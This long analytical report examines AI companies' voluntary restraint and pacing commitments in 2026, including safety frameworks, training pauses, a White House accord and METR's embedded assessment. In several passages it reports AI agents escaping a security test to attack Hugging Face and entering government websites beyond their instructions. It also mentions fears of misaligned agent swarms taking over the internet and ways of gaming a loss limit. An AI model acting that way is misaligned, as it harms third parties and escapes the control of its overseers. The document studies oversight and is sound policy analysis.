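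These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences against thieves. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from investigators. The scores also can't establish whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already suited the commitments.

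The study also provides little evidence about restraint, because the commitments required so little of it. None of the 30 questions was about whether a company had withheld a model. A company could have released a model after publishing frightening test results and still scored full marks.

The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be "intolerable". They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risks below those thresholds. This promise meets Jurkovich's test for a norm better than most AI pledges do, because it specifies who must refrain and from what. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed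 them, so a company could keep the promise by setting them high. The signatories added that their approaches "may evolve in the future". Researchers at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to be able to block unsafe models, as they can block unsafe medicines.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Most companies that carried out the Seoul promise did so through a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability triggers. Anthropic wrote the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

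The rules are conditional. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic must screen what users ask and what the model answers, control who gets exemptions, and guard the weights more closely. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has a "critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

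Companies have followed these rules when the safeguards were not too burdensome. Anthropic switched on its weapons safeguards in May 2025 and judged the burden reasonable in its own review of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies had introduced similar screening for biological weapons. Anthropic's restraint on this point seems to have spread to other companies.

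Anthropic originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The first version of Anthropic's rules let the company loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover competition. It could now loosen its rules if a competitor "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and in that case it would also make the argument for regulation to the US government.

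In April 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the change publicly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

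On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and removed the promise to pause. Its main argument was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

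Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had been harder to use than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the uncertain results persuaded nobody. No single company could achieve the strictest security Anthropic had envisaged, either. The research organization RAND describes defences against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

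Another flaw in the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have meant expensive safeguards or even a pause. This mattered in February 2026. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic wasn't ignoring the danger, since it did publish the report it had promised on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

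Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also wait if it can't yet make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. If a single competitor introduces a better and affordable safeguard, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

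Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them has weak safeguards or won't reveal what it has. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait then. In Granovetter's terms, the company that had offered to restrain itself first now waits for others to do so.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more openness. It now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its weapons safeguards. Anthropic set the goal itself, compared the system with the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same work, and decided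 that the goal had been met.

Whether this broke a promise depends on how firm the promise was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken one, and that some no longer saw any value in AI companies' safety commitments. Williams and Freund, who had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, were more forgiving. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise that the company would have used the exception to escape anyway. But they pointed out that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and feared that other companies would use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

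Their defence is reasonable as a judgment of Anthropic's honesty, but it implies that the promise was never worth much as a restraint. Anthropic wrote that no company had yet had to choose between pausing alone and carrying on, and it gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice. Its long public explanation suggests that it expected blame, which is some evidence that people had begun to treat the pause as an obligation. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it would have had that freedom without a policy.

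### Holding back in 2026

Anthropic's costliest restraint on use was its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a risk to national security, which barred it from Pentagon contracts. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation in September. Anthropic kept to its limits despite the penalty, but the penalty came from its customer, and giving up a contract doesn't slow the development of AI.

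Developers' other sacrifices that year concerned the release and development of models. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers found them. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* praised the decision but pointed out that it was also self-interested, since limited access makes a model harder for rivals to copy and companies want to look responsible. The article also called the arrangement a cartel that could shut out smaller competitors in the name of safety.

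OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when its models escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the critical level for hacking. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese article *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the Brakes") that some of the paused work had already resumed, but that the largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitored.

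The Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), worked out that the two-week pause must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it would suspend any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, so outsiders had some warning. But they learned how long the pause was only when much of it was over, and they had only OpenAI's word that it had happened. Outsiders also can't tell a pause for safety from one caused by a training run that went badly, and some readers in China asked whether companies would start citing safety to explain such runs.

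OpenAI's commercial position at the time makes that suspicion a little less convincing. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and OpenAI's investors were already complaining about slow growth. A company in that position has more to lose by waiting. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said new models would still arrive soon and the pause would affect only later ones.

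A month later OpenAI paused again after finding that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. During the pause, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

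The Chinese developer Moonshot limited a model's hacking ability instead of withholding the model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot then published the weights, which lets other people try to train the missing skills back in.

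In the most recent case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work. News reports disagreed about what had been paused. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had delayed training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that it had paused general release. The difference matters because a pause in training is much harder for outsiders to check than a pause in release.

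| Act | What the company gave up | For how long | What triggered it | Who could verify it | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview (April) | General sales of its strongest model | No end date at the announcement | The model's skill at finding security flaws | Anyone could see that it was not on general sale; partners could test it | Moonshot limited hacking skills in October, by a different method |
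| OpenAI's first pause (August) | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability | Only OpenAI | No known matching pause until Anthropic's in November |
| OpenAI's second pause (September) | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days | Agents entering government websites | Only OpenAI | No known matching pause until Anthropic's in November |
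| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A planned October release | About six weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Poor results in its own safety tests | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but not the test results | Possibly Anthropic in November |
| Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Permanent, unless others retrain the model | Fear of misuse | Anyone can test the released model, but not the unfiltered one | No known case |
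| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Training time | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic, and perhaps its outside evaluators | Too early to tell |

The delays were real sacrifices, but none with a known length lasted more than about six weeks, and OpenAI released a stronger model within seven weeks of its second pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after its announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much. Some may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful. Even a delay that costs little can be useful if the company spends the time on safeguards, and a company that loses little by delaying may be more willing to do it again.

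Verification improved towards the end of the year. In November OpenAI let four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could in principle confirm that a training run has stopped, but they arrived too late to check either of OpenAI's pauses.

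It is harder to show that any company held back because a rival had. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this might happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The early spread of safety frameworks is consistent with this. The pauses of 2026 are weaker evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents the same summer and could have reached the same decision independently. By November, Anthropic also faced protests outside its headquarters and public criticism from safety researchers, and both companies had joined wider calls to slow down.

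### Do standards erode when nothing goes wrong?

Several of these acts followed visible failures, which fits an argument that sociologists first developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had noticed on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters. Each time the shuttle came home safely, they and their managers became more willing to accept the damage. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, some engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, and managers overruled the engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule or acting in bad faith, because the organization gradually changes what it considers normal.

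*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies have the same weaknesses. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Each model that causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve, even if the company avoided disaster as much by luck as by caution. Safety researchers may discover a problem but lack the authority to delay a product. The companies also write and enforce the rules meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's own employees did most of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

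Barkett and colleagues write that their paper "cannot offer a smoking gun" and that "consistency is not proof". Companies revise their safety policies and lose safety staff, but both could also happen in an organization that is learning under difficult conditions. AI researchers are also much more aware of the danger than NASA's managers were. The full evidence of normalization usually emerges only after a disaster, when investigators can reconstruct the small decisions that led to it.

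They do suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or their standards are eroding. Companies that are learning should revise their commitments in response to new information about safety. If standards are eroding, revisions should follow competitive events and make the wording more permissive. Nobody has yet made this comparison across the industry, but Anthropic's published record gives some idea of what it might show.

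In October 2024 Anthropic admitted several lapses under its first policy, including finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability out of some tests. It judged the risk minimal. Its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because, Anthropic said, rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend on theft. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, citing its rivals.

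All of these changes made the rules easier to satisfy, and only the last was openly about competition. But Anthropic also tightened some rules. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in April 2026 it let the trust that helps oversee the company demand outside reviews of its risk reports. It also published each retreat and the reasons for it, whereas NASA's managers didn't realize they were retreating. The record fits erosion somewhat better than learning, but it comes from one company and includes only a few revisions.

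OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 looks more like learning, because it tightened its rules after its models attacked a real company. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced in 1986. If the argument about normalization is right, such rules will weaken again once the accident is far enough in the past. The best evidence would be whether OpenAI still spends as much on monitoring after a year in which its monitors find nothing.

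## Did the autumn 2026 calls to slow AI become a shared norm?

In September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest American AI developers publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. By early December many people expected the companies to practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. But the leaders still had no shared definition of "slow", and nobody could say what would count as a breach. The promises they had signed together concerned audits and oversight, and outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic found that progress there was speeding up.

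### From a staff petition to nine hours in September

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and political tools for pacing, so that the option would exist if needed, but did not ask their employers to slow down. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

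Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In Granovetter's terms, a company that would slow down if its rivals did won't do so until it learns that they would too, and a public list of names is an easy way to find out. Schulman also wanted companies to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

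That month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but no one had asked the agents to attack those targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Early in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then echoed him.

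In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of misaligned agents. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

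His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would permanently embed outside evaluators with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies, but made no unilateral commitment to limit its rate of progress.

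Amodei had thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

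Leaders of other AI companies responded to Amodei's essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

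Neither Musk's post nor Hassabis's committed his company to anything. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. If safety was the real reason, OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, raising a great deal of money. But investors had already been complaining about its growth, so it may have been a poor time to sell.

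The leaders had other reasons to sound cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Governments have often adopted norms partly for their reputations, so mixed motives don't rule out a norm, but they do make endorsements poor evidence of what a company will do when restraint becomes expensive.

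That night David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their appeal was either an election trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by an industry to get rules that suit it.

Sacks's challenge was fair, because each company controls its own training runs and can slow them whenever it likes. Martin argues that none had volunteered because they were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slowdown by everyone but fears that a rival would take advantage if it slowed down alone. Investors add to the pressure against slowing down, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. Anthropic had used the same argument about rivals in February to drop its promise to pause. The argument is weaker when four leading companies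 have all just said that they want to slow down, though an agreement among competitors to hold back a product might break antitrust law. OpenAI did pause some training eight days after Sacks's post, and Anthropic delayed its next model at the end of November. Both decisions partly met the challenge, but OpenAI was reacting to misbehaviour by its own agents.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to The Next Web, and none of the six executives came from a Chinese developer.

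The two-page accord set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company promised in September | What it promised in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
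| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | The team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | An auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | A first compliance review, which the company will "aim" to hold by 31 January 2027 |

None of these promises limits how fast a company may improve its models. A company could double its pace and still pass every audit if its controls worked as intended. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

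The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Huang told reporters that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Anyone who believes that has no reason to slow down, since the case for pacing depends on the view that capabilities can advance faster than the work of making them safe. Seventeen days after the essay, Amodei and Huang had both signed the accord, which did not address this disagreement.

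The December dates make the accord more useful. Jurkovich's test requires a norm to be specific enough for people to identify a violator, and from 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejected the whole approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of companies' unsafe decisions. His objection is hard to answer as long as the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Legislation looked unlikely that autumn, since Trump opposed it and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus in Congress "elusive". Liability was closer, since OpenAI was already facing a class action over the attack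 on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argued that the company was not excused because its agents had acted on their own.

In November Amodei asked for a law with five parts. It would require companies to assess risks, to have their models tested and audited, and to accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits, so that AI never took over its own improvement completely, and pace frontier development more generally. The accord has voluntary versions of some of the first three parts but nothing like the last two. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

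Agreement between countries had advanced least. Amodei thought the most feasible deal with China would be a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by joint rules for testing models before release. The hardest would be a speed limit on self-improving AI. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may help in an emergency but doesn't slow AI development.

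### Putting a number on slow

Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the July signers, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next piece, usually a short word or part of one. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Researchers measure pretraining loss between the two stages, on text the model has not seen. If the text has N pieces, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

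loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A model that was certain of every correct piece would have a loss of 0, and one that gave each correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. A low loss has usually meant a capable model. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. He suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Companies rarely reveal such data, because rivals can use it to judge how well a company's research is going.

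Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had also signed the July statement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own curve, and gave three reasons why loss alone would be a bad limit.

His main objection is that pretraining loss can't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. To show how much that leaves out, he compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability. The Japanese news site oaoage lists the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

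| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130, 133 and 140 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

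Kaplan also argues that a developer could cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed as capable as before, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) in *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite. A rule against pushing loss below a set level would therefore never restrict it. Auditors would spot this trick immediately, but they might miss a subtler one.

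Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make AI more dangerous even if it appeared to slow it.

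He would combine loss with three other measures: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies would also need a common test. Each now measures loss on text from its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the loss values. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test.

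Their bigger worry is that researchers would go on discovering better training methods that their companies couldn't use while the limit held. If the companies later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, progress could jump to roughly where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict that research as well. They also point out that Pachocki didn't say who would decide whether a company had exceeded the limit. They would still support his proposal, because even a flawed limit would provide some extra time and could improve with use.

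A limit on computing power would be hard to check because outsiders often can't tell how much a company has used. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people tend to overestimate the amount. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

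Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply are the most serious attempt so far to turn pacing into a rule. Two competitors disclosed data they would normally keep private so that they could argue about where to set a shared limit. But by early December they were still arguing about what to measure, and neither had proposed a numerical limit.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Amodei had called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. These evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. He took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The most detailed example of close outside scrutiny so far is a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff began work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on 29 October.

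METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and to interview about fifteen employees. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear right answers. Scores on the AECI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

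These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it had less access than an employee might have.

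Readers can't check most of the strongest evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is consistent with pacing, since publishing a company's best methods would help its rivals go faster. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's judgment on whether progress is dangerously fast.

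METR had negotiated the right to share its main conclusions freely, disclose that text had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the study but regrets the loss of the section on bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't examine its reasoning. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full text, which would let elected officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

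The study bears directly on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic reaches it when capabilities grow twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a filing for investors in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning line.

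Others doubt that AI is the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, so its doubling in late 2025 might be the same change arriving a year later. If so, Anthropic's progress is now faster but steady, and AI is not yet driving a self-reinforcing speedup. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry fits this explanation fairly well, and METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The redacted evidence might settle the question.

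For efforts to pace AI development, the access matters more than the exact number. A company let outsiders examine how fast it was developing AI, and they published a finding that embarrassed it. No joint promise made that autumn had produced anything comparable. But as long as companies can redact what evaluators find, this access will work better for confirming a specific fact, such as that a training run has stopped, than for informing public debate about speed.

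### Did anything slow down?

METR's study can't show whether the September appeals had any effect, because nearly all of its data predates them. Later evidence shows no sign of a slowdown. The charts Kaplan published in December included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model was markedly better than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

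OpenAI's curve is steeper still. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, so OpenAI's models now improve on this measure in about seven weeks as much as they used to in a year.

The steep fall may partly reflect OpenAI working through a backlog. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall should soon level off. But this burst of catching up continued through the months when OpenAI's leaders were endorsing restraint.

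The length of training runs is a better defence for the companies. Outside estimates cited by gw put the largest runs at three to four months, so a model finished in November probably began training before Amodei wrote his essay. Any effect of the September appeals on capabilities should appear in the models of early 2027. Companies can delay a release much faster than they can change what they train, but apart from OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, they mostly didn't. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 around the end of September, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

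The delays that did happen were small compared with the acceleration. If a company progressing at 1.9 times its old rate stopped completely for six weeks, it would still advance about 1.7 times as far that year as it used to (1.9 × 46/52). Anthropic's delay probably slowed it less than a full stop would have, since the company postponed training one model and did not halt its research.

Amodei had warned that under pacing "progress will still seem fast". That makes the policy easier to accept but failure harder to detect. To outsiders, a company that has slowed from three times its old pace to twice that pace looks the same as one that could never have gone faster than twice.

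### An emerging norm

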